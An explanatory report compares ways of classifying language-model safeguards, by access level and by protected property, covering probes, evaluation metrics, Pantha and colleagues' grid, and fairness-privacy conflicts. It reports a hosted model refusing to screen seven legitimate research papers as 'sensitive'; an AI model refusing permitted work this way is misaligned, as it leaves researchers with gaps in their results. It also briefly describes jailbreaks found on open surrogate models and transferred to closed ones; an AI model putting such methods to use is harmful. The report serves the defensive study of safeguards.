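# Classifying safeguards for large language models by access level and targeted property

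## What a safeguard is and what access to a model means

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, and a chat assistant produces its answers by picking one piece after another. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, so the models also learn falsehoods, prejudices and dangerous know-how. A safeguard is any measure, in training or in use, meant to keep a model's behaviour within set limits. Some safeguards stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, while others catch invented facts or show which document an answer came from.

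Many engineers say "guardrail" instead of "safeguard". In *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) define a guardrail fairly narrowly as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and decides whether and how to act on them to reduce a risk. Their survey of the same year, *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, treats the two words as synonyms. The narrow sense is more useful because it leaves "safeguard" free to cover measures that change the model itself.

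Choosing a safeguard requires knowing which property it protects and how much access to the model it needs. Pantha and colleagues published a grid in November 2024 that sorts safeguards by both. Access matters because users can't see most of what happens between a question and its answer.

### From a question to an answer

In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) follow the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" through a model. Before the model receives the question, software adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of the question. In their example, the system prompt is little more than a request to answer concisely and correctly. A safeguard can already act at this stage by checking the text and refusing to pass it on, by rewording it, or by adding to it. One way to add to it is retrieval-augmented generation, in which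 the software fetches relevant documents, such as an encyclopaedia entry on Darwin, and places them in the prompt for the model to use.

Next, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. Jurafsky and Martin's prompt has 29 tokens. The model then replaces each token number with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token's meaning.

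These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds a correction to them. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for one position in the text:

h(new) = h(old) + attention term + feed-forward term

The attention term brings in information from other positions, while the feed-forward term works on each position separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position. A 29-token prompt would produce about 3.8 million activations in that model, even counting only one list of 4,096 per position at each layer, which is too many for a person to read. A safeguard can run a classifier on the activations or alter them during the computation to push the answer in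 some direction. It can also change the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training that determine what each layer does to every prompt.

After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Researchers often work with the logarithm of a token's probability, called the token log-probability. It is closer to zero for more likely tokens, at about −0.82 for "all" and −2.53 for "that".

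A safeguard that reads these probabilities gets some indication of how strongly the model favours one continuation. One that changes the scores can forbid a token by lowering its score until its probability is zero. Dong and colleagues describe LMQL, a tool from ETH Zurich that enforces content and format rules partly in this way.

A program then has to pick a token. Always picking the most likely one gives dull and repetitive text, so most systems draw at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.59. For the question about *The Origin of Species*, the likely first pick is "Charles". The program appends it to the text and runs the model again, and the next pick is probably "Darwin". This repeats until the model produces a token that marks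 the end of the answer. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs, so a safeguard can ask it several times and compare the answers. A safeguard can also check, block or replace the text of an answer before the user receives it.

### What each level of access exposes

Black-box access lets someone only send prompts and read answers, like an ordinary user of a chat service. It is enough for checking text, for retrieval-augmented generation and for asking the same question several times.

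Gray-box access adds some internal information, typically the token probabilities. White-box access means being able to read or change the activations, the weights or the gradients. A gradient measures how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, and training consists largely of using gradients to adjust the weights and reduce that error. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It is classed as white-box access because it changes the weights, although some companies will fine-tune a model on a customer's examples without giving the customer the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published all the weights, has white-box access to it.

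Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, added a category called outside-the-box access, which is information about how developers made and deployed a model, including training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests. This category does not correspond to any point on the path from prompt to answer. They had outside auditors in mind. If an auditor learns that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training examples, that suggests which social biases to test for. The designer of a safeguard can use the information in the same way. Someone can have this information without access to the model, or have the weights and know almost nothing about the data behind them.

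Authors do not all draw the lines between black-box, gray-box and white-box access in the same places. Casper and colleagues, for example, count access to some activations as gray-box. The terms come from software testing and computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *black box testing* as examining what a program does "without peering into its internal structures or workings". Its entry for *White Box Testing* describes the opposite and lists "glass box testing" as another name. In security, the labels describe how much an attacker knows. NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine-learning systems this way, from full knowledge of the system to little or no knowledge and only the ability to send it queries. When applied to safeguards, the labels describe the defender's access, which may differ from the attacker's. For example, a company with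 full access to its own model may face attackers who have only a chat window.

### Guarded models and helper models

Many safeguards contain a language model of their own. In this report, the guarded model is the one whose behaviour the safeguard should limit, and the helper model is the one within the safeguard that does the judging.

Llama Guard, released by Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023), is a helper model. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b, a model with about seven billion weights, on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house testers had labelled as safe or unsafe. Its input is a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's side or the assistant's. Its output is the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories. In one of their examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant replies,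 "Go to the zoo, steal one." The correct output is "safe" for the question and "unsafe" for the reply, with criminal planning as the category.

Llama Guard receives only the text that passes into and out of the guarded model, so it needs only black-box access to that model. Meta's researchers changed Llama Guard's own weights and take its score from the probability of its first output token, but the classification counts only access to the guarded model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) follow the same convention in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, where they call text classifiers "black-box" methods even when they fine-tuned the classifiers themselves.

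A helper model can be expensive to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a second model of comparable ability to check every interaction could double the cost. Their alternative, which Google has deployed on Gemini, uses activations that the guarded model computes anyway.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that people train on a model's activations. The simplest sort multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. For activations x₁ to xₙ, in the form that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use for harmful content:

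p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. It gives 0.5 when the sum is zero, approaches 1 as the sum increases, and approaches 0 as it decreases. Suppose there were only three activations, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, with weights 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −1. The sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 1 = 0.5, and the probe's score is about 0.62. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.6, the probe flags the text.

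To find the probe's weights, researchers run the guarded model on labelled examples, record its activations, and adjust the probe until it scores harmful examples close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. The guarded model's own weights don't change. A probe on one layer of 4,096 activations has 4,097 numbers to learn, compared with seven billion for Llama Guard. A classifier this small can work only if the activations already encode the targeted property in a form that a weighted sum can detect. McKenzie and colleagues point out that this is roughly true for a number of concepts, but it needs to be tested each time. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what the intermediate layers of a neural network contribute, rather than to build a safeguard.

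A probe gives each token a score, and its designers must choose how to combine these scores into a verdict on a whole conversation. Averaging can hide a few harmful words in a long harmless text, while taking the highest score can let a single token trigger a false alarm. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues average over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens during training. Other designs replace the weighted sum with a larger computation. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) carries information forward from earlier messages and has about 350,000 trainable parameters, which is still far smaller than a helper model.

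### Measuring whether a safeguard works

Probes and helper models usually produce a score, and researchers often use three measures to test them. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain forbidden output that succeed. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests or answers that the safeguard wrongly flags. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

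A hypothetical detector gives four harmful requests scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless requests scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The model it guards would comply with all four harmful requests if nothing stopped it. The results depend on where the operator sets the threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful requests that get through | Attack success rate | Harmless requests flagged | False positive rate |
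|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The AUROC is the same in every row. There are 4 × 5 = 20 ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one, and the harmful one has the higher score in 17 of them, which gives 0.85.

The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors but can overstate how well they work. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious damage. Their best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. But when they allowed it to flag only 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best text classifier caught 55%. They concluded that neither was sufficient on its own where a false alarm directly affects a user.

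An attack success rate measures the whole system, not only the safeguard. Alfano and colleagues replayed a set of attacks on Beam, a model from Reflection AI, and estimated that their probe cut the rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Even without the probe, Beam resisted more than nine in ten of these attacks.

False positive rates depend heavily on which harmless examples the testers choose. Alfano and colleagues allowed their probe to flag up to 5% of harmless sessions, but they had picked difficult ones. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on real traffic, where most requests are far from borderline, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports probes that flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. It also reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another,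 and it advises operators to recalibrate a probe and measure its false positive rate on their own data.

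## The case for sorting safeguards by the access they need

Whether an operator can build a given safeguard depends largely on their access to the model. Pantha and colleagues organised their grid around this fact in *Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science* (November 2024), a paper for people who use language models in research. They argue that general-purpose guardrails do too little about problems that matter in research, such as outdated findings and missing credit to sources.

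The grid has 25 rows for strategies and 12 columns for properties. Nine of the strategies are white-box, ten are gray-box and six are black-box. Where a strategy is judged relevant to a property, the cell lists references to earlier research.

### What access makes possible

Many operators reach a model only through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. They can't attach a probe to the model's activations or rebuild its layers. Dong and colleagues report that before large language models, researchers mostly worked with white-box techniques that improved a model during training. They say developers moved towards guardrails that check inputs and outputs from outside because the new models were complex and companies kept models such as ChatGPT closed.

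The interface sometimes limits which safeguards an operator can use. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes a way to estimate whether a security guardrail has judged an input correctly, using only the input and the guardrail's verdict. The experiments included GPT-5.4, accessed through an API endpoint that did not return token probabilities for the verdicts. A safeguard that needs those probabilities can't run on that endpoint, so the operator has only black-box access for this purpose.

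Limited access also restricts defenders more than attackers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, and some methods of finding one need the model's gradients. Dong and colleagues point out that most of these white-box attacks can still work against closed models. The attacker finds the prompt using a surrogate, an open model whose gradients they can read, and then tries it on the closed one. An operator who needs to change a closed model's weights has no equivalent workaround, because fine-tuning an open model doesn't change the closed model their users are talking to.

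Two projects in *Safe and Effective Use of Large Language Models in Scientific Research* (2026), the programme of a European Geosciences Union conference session, illustrate the trade-off between control and effort. Atrio and colleagues built an assistant for Earth observation on Mistral Small 3.2, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters (weights). Because they had the weights, they could fine-tune the model for their field. They also added document retrieval and a module that detects hallucinations. The project involved assembling a corpus of 3 billion tokens, another 4 billion tokens of synthetic training examples and a test set of 7,500 items.

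Derdouri and Masago used Qwen Max as a hosted service to screen 11,688 records for a review of land-use research. The job took about a day on one workstation and cost roughly $106. However, the model refused to process 7 of the 2,084 papers that reached the deeper screening stage, labeling their geopolitical content "sensitive", and the refusals clustered in contested regions. Derdouri and Masago recommend logging such refusals and auditing for the gaps they leave. A team with the model's weights could also have tried to train the refusals away, which was not possible with the hosted service.

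All of this supports the claim that some safeguarding methods are impossible without a certain level of access. It's a much bigger step to say that some *properties* are out of reach without it, because developers can often rework a method. For example, *RIB-Guard* defends against jailbreaks with an information bottleneck, which strips an input down to the part that matters for the answer. Earlier defences of this type relied on white-box optimisation. *RIB-Guard* pursues the same goal for models behind an API and tests its version on a GPT-4 model, assuming no access to the model's parameters, hidden states, gradients or the details of how it splits text into tokens.

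Perhaps for this reason, other classifications give access a smaller role. In *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, suitability for black-box models is one of several dimensions, which also include when a guardrail acts and whether it explains its decisions.

### How Pantha and colleagues made the grid

The access labels come from the survey by Dong and colleagues, who used them to compare jailbreaks. Their white-box and black-box attackers are much the same as in other security work, but their gray-box attacker has partial access, typically to some of the training data. Pantha and colleagues say they extended this scheme from attacks to defences.

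Dong and colleagues use the labels white-box, gray-box and black-box to describe what an attacker can see, while the grid uses them to describe how far a safeguard reaches into the model. In the grid, white-box strategies work on the model's architecture and parameters, black-box strategies leave the model unchanged, and gray-box strategies combine internal changes with outside checks. "Gray-box" in the grid therefore has little to do with token probabilities, which is what the term usually refers to in this report. Some rows also fit their label badly. For instance, policy gradient fine-tuning is in the gray-box group even though it changes the weights.

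The 12 columns come under four headings:

- **Trustworthiness:** verification, uncertainty identification, attribution, consistency, hallucination identification, knowledge contextualization and time sensitivity.
- **Ethics and bias:** fairness and societal impact.
- **Safety:** robustness and harmfulness detection.
- **Legal:** intellectual property (IP) and copyright.

Several of these match the eight properties that Dong and colleagues review.

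A separate diagram colours the properties by how much existing guardrails would have to change for scientific use. Blue means very little change and covers verification, uncertainty identification, consistency, fairness, robustness and harmfulness detection, as well as privacy and compliance, which have no column in the grid. Orange means significant refinement and covers attribution, hallucination identification and societal impact. Red marks properties for which guardrails are underdeveloped or missing, according to the paper: time sensitivity, knowledge contextualization, and IP and copyright. In the paper's example of a time sensitivity failure, a model confidently describes vaccine research that the field has already moved past. Farming advice that suits a temperate region but ruins crops in a dry one is a failure of knowledge contextualization. Uncoloured boxes show areas already covered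 across many domains, by the paper's classification.

The table below shows four of the columns, turned on their side so that each property has a row.

| Property | White-box strategies | Gray-box strategies | Black-box strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (blue) | Model fine-tuning; architectural modifications; regularization methods; customized loss functions | Ensemble modeling; human-in-the-loop systems; hybrid feedback mechanisms; dynamic parameter adjustment | Output filtering; rule-based post-processing |
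| Uncertainty identification (blue) | Adversarial training; confidence scoring | Ensemble modeling; hybrid feedback mechanisms; selective response generation; post-hoc explainability tools | Adversarial input detection |
| Fairness (blue) | Model fine-tuning; bias mitigation techniques; adversarial training | Human-in-the-loop systems; semi-supervised learning; policy gradient fine-tuning | Rule-based post-processing; content moderation |
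| Attribution (orange) | Model fine-tuning; knowledge base integration | Human-in-the-loop systems; retrieval-augmented generation; hybrid feedback mechanisms; semi-supervised learning | Rule-based post-processing; plagiarism detection |

Pantha and colleagues describe about 15 of the 25 strategies and only name the rest, so some of the explanations below rely on the usual meanings of the terms.

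Most of the white-box strategies change how a model learns or what it consists of. Architectural modifications add parts to the network, such as a memory. Regularization limits how closely a model fits its training examples, while a customized loss function changes the error that training minimizes, for example by penalizing contradictions. In adversarial training, developers train the model on inputs designed to cause errors. Bias mitigation techniques build fairness into the model, and knowledge base integration connects it to a store of facts. Confidence scoring estimates how likely each answer is to be right.

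The gray-box group is more mixed. Ensemble modeling combines or compares the answers of several models, and human-in-the-loop systems have experts check outputs. Hybrid feedback joins an internal check to an external one. One example pairs rules applied to the output with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model's behaviour meets a given standard. Dynamic parameter adjustment presumably means changing a model's settings while it is in use. Selective response generation withholds low-confidence answers. Post-hoc explainability tools estimate, after the fact, what led to an answer. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on both labelled and unlabelled data, and policy gradient fine-tuning adjusts a model so that highly rated answers become more likely.

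Black-box strategies include output filtering, which passes answers through a checker such as Llama Guard, and rule-based post-processing, which tests them against predefined rules. Content moderation screens for harmful or inappropriate material. Adversarial input detection looks for prompts meant to exploit the model, and plagiarism detection compares its output with existing text.

### The claimed trade-offs

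According to Pantha and colleagues, white-box strategies give the most precise control and suit sensitive scientific data. They also require the most resources, namely computing power, specialists in the scientific field, and large, high-quality datasets. Training on human feedback needs curated examples and continuous human oversight, and someone has to keep updating the model as scientific knowledge changes. Pantha and colleagues concede that these demands may put white-box strategies out of reach for smaller organisations.

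They consider black-box strategies cheap, adaptable and easy to add to an existing model. But such a safeguard depends on its rules and filters, which can fail on complicated or subtle cases. It may also delay the answer, and it offers little control over the model's deeper behaviour. They rate gray-box strategies as middling, with more flexibility than white-box ones but less control. Costs may also be high because the operator has to work both inside and outside the model.

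The claim that deeper access costs more is a sensible first guess, but the paper gives no figures for it. The claim also depends on which strategies the paper includes. The white-box costs it describes are mainly those of training a large model. The grid has no row for probes, which need white-box access but no retraining of the guarded model. Probes can be cheaper than a black-box safeguard that runs a second model, as Kramár and colleagues argued for Gemini. So the claim holds for retraining, but it isn't a general rule about access.

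### What the cells can support

Pantha and colleagues fill a cell in the grid when they have something to cite for it, and 91 of the 300 cells are filled. No cell contains a success rate, a false positive rate or any other measurement. They present the grid as a set of guidelines and leave empirical validation to future work.

Taken at face value, the grid weakens the case for deeper access. The six black-box strategies together cover all 12 properties, while the white-box and gray-box groups each cover 11, with no entry for IP and copyright. An operator who trusted the grid would conclude that API access is enough to address every property at least to some degree.

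Much of that coverage comes from one row, rule-based post-processing, which fills 11 of the 12 columns. Without it, the black-box group would have no entries for time sensitivity or knowledge contextualization. All 11 cells cite the same work, on Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit. The row is probably so full because the toolkit's users write their own rules for how a conversation may go, and they can write a rule about almost anything. But a rule may not be able to recognise that a medical finding is out of date.

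The survey by Dong and colleagues, which supplied the access labels, also contains a checklist of toolkits that conflicts with this row of the grid. They credit NeMo with handling uncertainty but not fairness or robustness, while the grid has entries for fairness and robustness and a gap only for uncertainty. The checklist contains no test results either, so it can't show which survey is right. Because the two surveys give opposite answers on three properties of NeMo, they are a poor basis for choosing it.

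The grid's colours don't match its cells well. The time sensitivity and knowledge contextualization columns are red, yet each lists seven strategies, while the blue columns for uncertainty identification and robustness list seven and five. Those two red columns also list the same strategies with the same references, so the grid can't help anyone who needs to treat them as separate problems.

Privacy and compliance have the opposite problem, because the paper lists both among the properties that need little adaptation but gives neither a column. The colour given to compliance also contradicts the paper's text, which uses the word partly to mean finding similar research and suitable grants, and states that no guardrail yet addresses this.

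### Checking the references

Only some of the sampled references support their cells. Llama Guard is a reasonable reference for output filtering against harmful content, because Meta built it for that purpose. For ensembles and uncertainty, Pantha and colleagues cite Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), who trained several neural networks and used their combined predictions to estimate uncertainty. For both confidence scoring and selective response generation, they cite Jiang and colleagues (2021), who studied whether language models' confidence in their answers matches how often those answers are right. One of these two strategies is classed as white-box and the other as gray-box.

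Plagiarism detection has weaker support. The only paper cited for it, under both attribution and copyright, is *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021), which describes an attack that got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word. This is good evidence that models copy, and so that a plagiarism detector might be useful. But the paper doesn't show that such a detector works, and the attack doesn't identify the source to credit when a model paraphrases.

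The row for adversarial training has filled cells for verification, uncertainty, hallucination, fairness, robustness and harmfulness. The same two papers are cited for all six. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) trained a predictor against an adversary that tried to guess a protected attribute, such as a person's gender, from the predictions. If the adversary fails, the predictions reveal less about the attribute. This directly supports the fairness cell but has little to do with the other five, since "adversarial" here refers to a contest between two networks, and nobody trained the predictor on hostile prompts. The second paper, by Carlini and colleagues (2019), measures how far models memorise secrets in their training data. That is a privacy problem, and privacy is one of the two properties without a column.

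Other references seem to be in the wrong place. *BayesFormer: Transformer with Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) appears in two cells under consistency but none under uncertainty. Human-in-the-loop systems fill nine cells, all citing a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues that used people's preferences to train software to play Atari games and control simulated robots, but Pantha and colleagues mean experts who check a model's answers as it gives them. The only black-box entry for uncertainty, adversarial input detection, cites an evaluation of how well ChatGPT handles hostile and unfamiliar inputs, not a detector.

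For fine-tuning, one of the two references contradicts its placement in the grid. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on human feedback and found small improvements in toxicity but none in bias. The grid lists the paper under fairness and leaves the harmfulness cell for fine-tuning empty. Fine-tuning may well reduce bias when developers target bias, but this paper doesn't show that.

The cells in the survey table look like findings, though many surveys cite loosely and it would be unfair to hold a survey table to the standard of an experiment. A research group that wanted better attribution and had only an API could see "plagiarism detection" in the table and assume that somebody had shown it to work. The access labels are more reliable, because the reasons an operator can't read withheld probabilities or retrain a closed model don't depend on any of these references.

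### What came after

There appears to be no published test of the grid since 2024, and no sign that others have adopted it. Rahul Ramachandran, one of Pantha's co-authors, has since worked on a different approach. *Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)* (Ramachandran and Ramasubramanian, 2026), a NASA technical memorandum, sets out a method for designing AI agents with the help of scientists, developers and helper agents. According to an abstract in the EGU programme, each stage of the method ends with people reviewing written specifications, including evaluation criteria. The abstract reports that this design process led to more efficient development and better performance on complex queries in one scientific use case. It does not mention access levels or the grid.

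*Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026), a paper from Argonne National Laboratory, addresses the same problem without citing the grid. It proposes a safeguards framework for science that sorts threats by whether an attack happens during training or during use, and defends against them in three layers: continuous adversarial testing, a safety agent inside the system and controls at its boundary. An operator using this framework can start by asking what might go wrong and work out later what access the remedy needs. The framework has the same gap as the grid, since the researchers were still building prototypes and left measurements of effectiveness and computing overhead to later publications.

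## The case for sorting safeguards by the property they protect

Sorting safeguards by access level shows operators which ones they could build, but not which ones they need. Dong and colleagues argue that the hard part of building a guardrail is often deciding precisely what it has to prevent. Rules on AI differ between countries, and a company may worry less about personal data on an internal system than on a public one. The requirements also depend on what the system is for. A filter that blocks words such as "guns" and "crime" might suit a children's homework assistant, but it would severely limit a tool for crime prevention.

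Dong and colleagues want developers to build guardrails the way engineers build safety-critical software for cars and aircraft, starting with a specification and ending with tests against it. People from several disciplines would agree on the specification for each application. Dong and colleagues consider it unjustified to block any text whose predicted toxicity exceeds a threshold, as is common practice. On this view, safeguards should be sorted first by the property they protect and then by access level.

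### Eight properties and six tools

In their survey, Dong and colleagues use a checklist to show which of six tools address each of eight properties. They leave out accuracy, which they think should come from the model rather than the guardrail.

| Property | Meaning in the survey | Tools with a tick |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Output that is untrue, illogical or irrelevant to the prompt | All six |
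| Fairness | Absence of social bias, such as assuming that a chief executive is a man | Llama Guard, Guardrails AI, TruLens |
| Privacy | Protection of personal information (the same heading covers copyright) | NeMo |
| Robustness | Steady performance when someone alters the input, by accident or to cause an error | None |
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable output that might drive someone out of a discussion | All six |
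| Legality | Absence of illicit content | Llama Guard |
| Out-of-distribution inputs | Handling of inputs unlike the training data or irrelevant to the task | Guardrails AI |
| Uncertainty | Ability to tell how reliable an answer is | NeMo, Guardrails AI, TruLens |

The tools in the table do quite different jobs. Llama Guard is a classifier, and NeMo uses conversation rules. Guardrails AI checks an answer against a written specification and can prompt the model to try again. Guidance AI and LMQL restrict what the model can generate, for example to a fixed format. TruLens scores an application's answers so that developers can improve it. Dong and colleagues note that its design does not constrain inputs or outputs, so it does not meet their own definition of a guardrail. It still has as many ticks in the table as Llama Guard.

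The survey gives no criteria for a tick. A tick probably means that the tool can be set up to address the property, not that it does so effectively. The empty row for robustness is at least consistent with research the survey cites, which found that external guardrails, including NeMo, only slightly reduced the success of jailbreaks.

The table dates from the June 2024 preprint, and the October 2025 journal version ticks the same 21 of its 48 cells. The table still describes the original Llama Guard, although Meta has since released newer versions. An operator choosing a tool today should treat it as a record of 2024.

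The journal version did change the material around the table. Dong and colleagues added examples of the six tools in use, from clinical assistants to customer service at Amazon and Flipkart. These examples are evidence that people have adopted the tools, but not that they work, and one of the sources is a post on Nvidia's own developer blog. Dong and colleagues also added discussions of models that handle images and sound, the differences between open and commercial models, and why guardrails have no standard test. Each property needs its own measure, and existing datasets mostly cover one property at a time.

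### What a safeguard has to observe

The eight properties differ in kind. Toxicity is a property of a single answer. Whether an answer is threatening doesn't depend on what the model told other users, so a safeguard can judge it from the answer and, where context matters, the prompt.

Fairness is usually a property of a set of answers. In the survey's example, a model replies "he" when asked who is likely to be a CEO and "she" when asked about a secretary. One story about a male chief executive is fine, and the bias becomes visible only when nearly all the stories make the chief executive a man. Dong and colleagues therefore expect a definition of fairness to be "distribution-based rather than point-based", so that a test compares distributions of answers.

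One formal definition of fairness, demographic parity, requires the probability of a favourable outcome to be the same for every group. Suppose a screening assistant recommends 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. Nobody could detect this gap of 20 percentage points from a single recommendation, and neither could a filter that checks answers one at a time. To detect it, a safeguard has to keep records across many users or send the model test prompts that differ only in the group they mention. Checking consistency also requires comparing answers, since two contradictory answers to the same question can each look reasonable.

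Attribution depends on the link between an answer and a source. A model may correctly state that *The Origin of Species* appeared in 1859 and cite a document that doesn't mention the date. To catch the bad citation, a safeguard needs the document as well as the answer. The document is easy to get when the operator's own software fetched it. If the model learned the fact in training, the source is somewhere in the training data, which few operators can inspect.

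Tools that check for hallucination can test different properties. NeMo generates extra answers from the guarded model, two by default, and checks whether they support the original one. This would miss a falsehood that the model repeats every time. TruLens can check whether the retrieved text supports the answer, but that would miss an error copied from the text. An operator who specifies "no hallucinations" still has to decide which of these failures matters.

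The next table applies the same test to all eight properties and to two others, consistency and attribution, which have columns in the grid by Pantha and colleagues.

| Property | What a safeguard must observe |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | One answer, often with its prompt |
| Legality | One answer with its prompt, and the law that applies |
| Fairness | Many answers, compared across groups of people |
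| Consistency | Several answers to the same question |
| Robustness | Answers to a prompt and to altered versions of it |
| Uncertainty | A confidence estimate for an answer and, to test such estimates, a record of which answers were right |
| Attribution | An answer and its source |
| Hallucination | An answer, plus either a source or further answers |
| Privacy | An answer, and which facts about a person are confidential |
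| Out-of-distribution inputs | An input, and a description of the training data or the intended task |

Several rows require information that no level of access to the model provides. Someone with all the weights still doesn't know which facts a patient wants to keep confidential, or which country's law applies to a user. This is a good argument for sorting safeguards by property first.

### When requirements conflict

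An operator's requirements may conflict with each other. Dong and colleagues note that any two of fairness, privacy and robustness can conflict. They also point out that tools such as NeMo apply each rule independently, and that it is unclear how such tools would handle conflicting rules.

In *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling*, Matzken, Eger and Habernal (2023) report that earlier work on classification suggested that protecting privacy made bias worse. They set out to test whether the same holds for models that generate text.

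In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) found such a conflict in chat models. They measured "awareness", the share of relevant questions that a model handles appropriately, for example by refusing to reveal someone's social security number (privacy) or avoiding a discriminatory reply (fairness). They report that fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples to raise its privacy awareness significantly lowered its fairness awareness.

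Their main comparison covers four models and four fine-tuning methods. With full fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B's privacy score rose from 0.74 to 0.79 while its fairness score fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Fairness fell in all 16 combinations of model and method, but privacy rose in only 10. Both scores fell in the other six, which include all four Llama 2 combinations. A simple trade-off can't explain those six. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may have damaged the models in some way.

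Qian and colleagues suggest that some of a model's weights affect both fairness and privacy, so training for one disturbs the other. Their method, SPIN, estimates each weight's importance by multiplying the weight by its gradient, once with fairness examples and once with privacy examples. It then sets to zero the weights that score highly on both, except those needed for general tasks. Fairness and privacy scores rose in all four models, reaching 0.75 and 0.84 in Qwen2-7B.

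SPIN needs white-box access, and the experiment tested only a narrow kind of fairness. Qian and colleagues score each answer separately, so a model could do well on their measure and still recommend one group of applicants more often than another.

Safety can also conflict with usefulness. Dong and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT's replies to sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140 between March and June 2023. For conflicts between any properties, they propose working out which combinations of properties are achievable and discarding any combination that is worse than another on every property. The operator would still have to choose among those that remain.

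### One general guard or several specialised ones

If properties need different observations, it seems natural to give each its own safeguard. The best evidence for this comes from a single area, harmful content. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared single guards with a team of specialists. It used GuardZoo, a set of 32,460 examples that the team assembled from nine existing datasets, with the unsafe ones sorted into 15 categories. Three commercial language models labelled every example. Their label was kept for the 20,133 examples on which all three agreed, and people decided the rest.

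The RouteGuard system begins with a router, a model that selects which specialists should examine a conversation. The five specialists are small helper models, each with about 0.6 billion weights, and they cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The router can select several at once, which matters because 35% of the unsafe examples belong to more than one category. It can also select none if the conversation looks harmless.

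Mo and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (P), the share of a guard's flags that are correct, and recall (R), the share of real cases that it flags. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and the scores here are on a scale from 0 to 100. The single guards in the comparison had the same training data as RouteGuard.

| Test data | Task | RouteGuard-8B | Best single guard |
|---|---|---|---|
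| Same sources as the training data | Detecting unsafe examples | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| Same sources as the training data | Naming the category | 72.2 | 71.8 |
| Two sources left out of training | Detecting unsafe examples | 66.3 | 66.1 |
| Two sources left out of training | Naming the category | 53.0 | 46.4 |

Specialisation made almost no difference to whether the system detected unsafe content, but it did help identify the type of harm in unfamiliar data. An operator who only wants to block bad answers gains little from this, but one who sends self-harm and fraud cases to different teams gains more. RouteGuard-8B is also larger than any 8-billion-parameter guard in the comparison, because it has a router of that size plus the five specialists.

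The benefit varied by area. On agent safety, the small specialist guard scored 94 and a general guard of the same size scored 81. On non-violent misconduct, the general guard was slightly ahead, at 83 to 82. A separate guard may help with agent safety because the rules, such as not deleting emails without permission, differ from those in ordinary content moderation.

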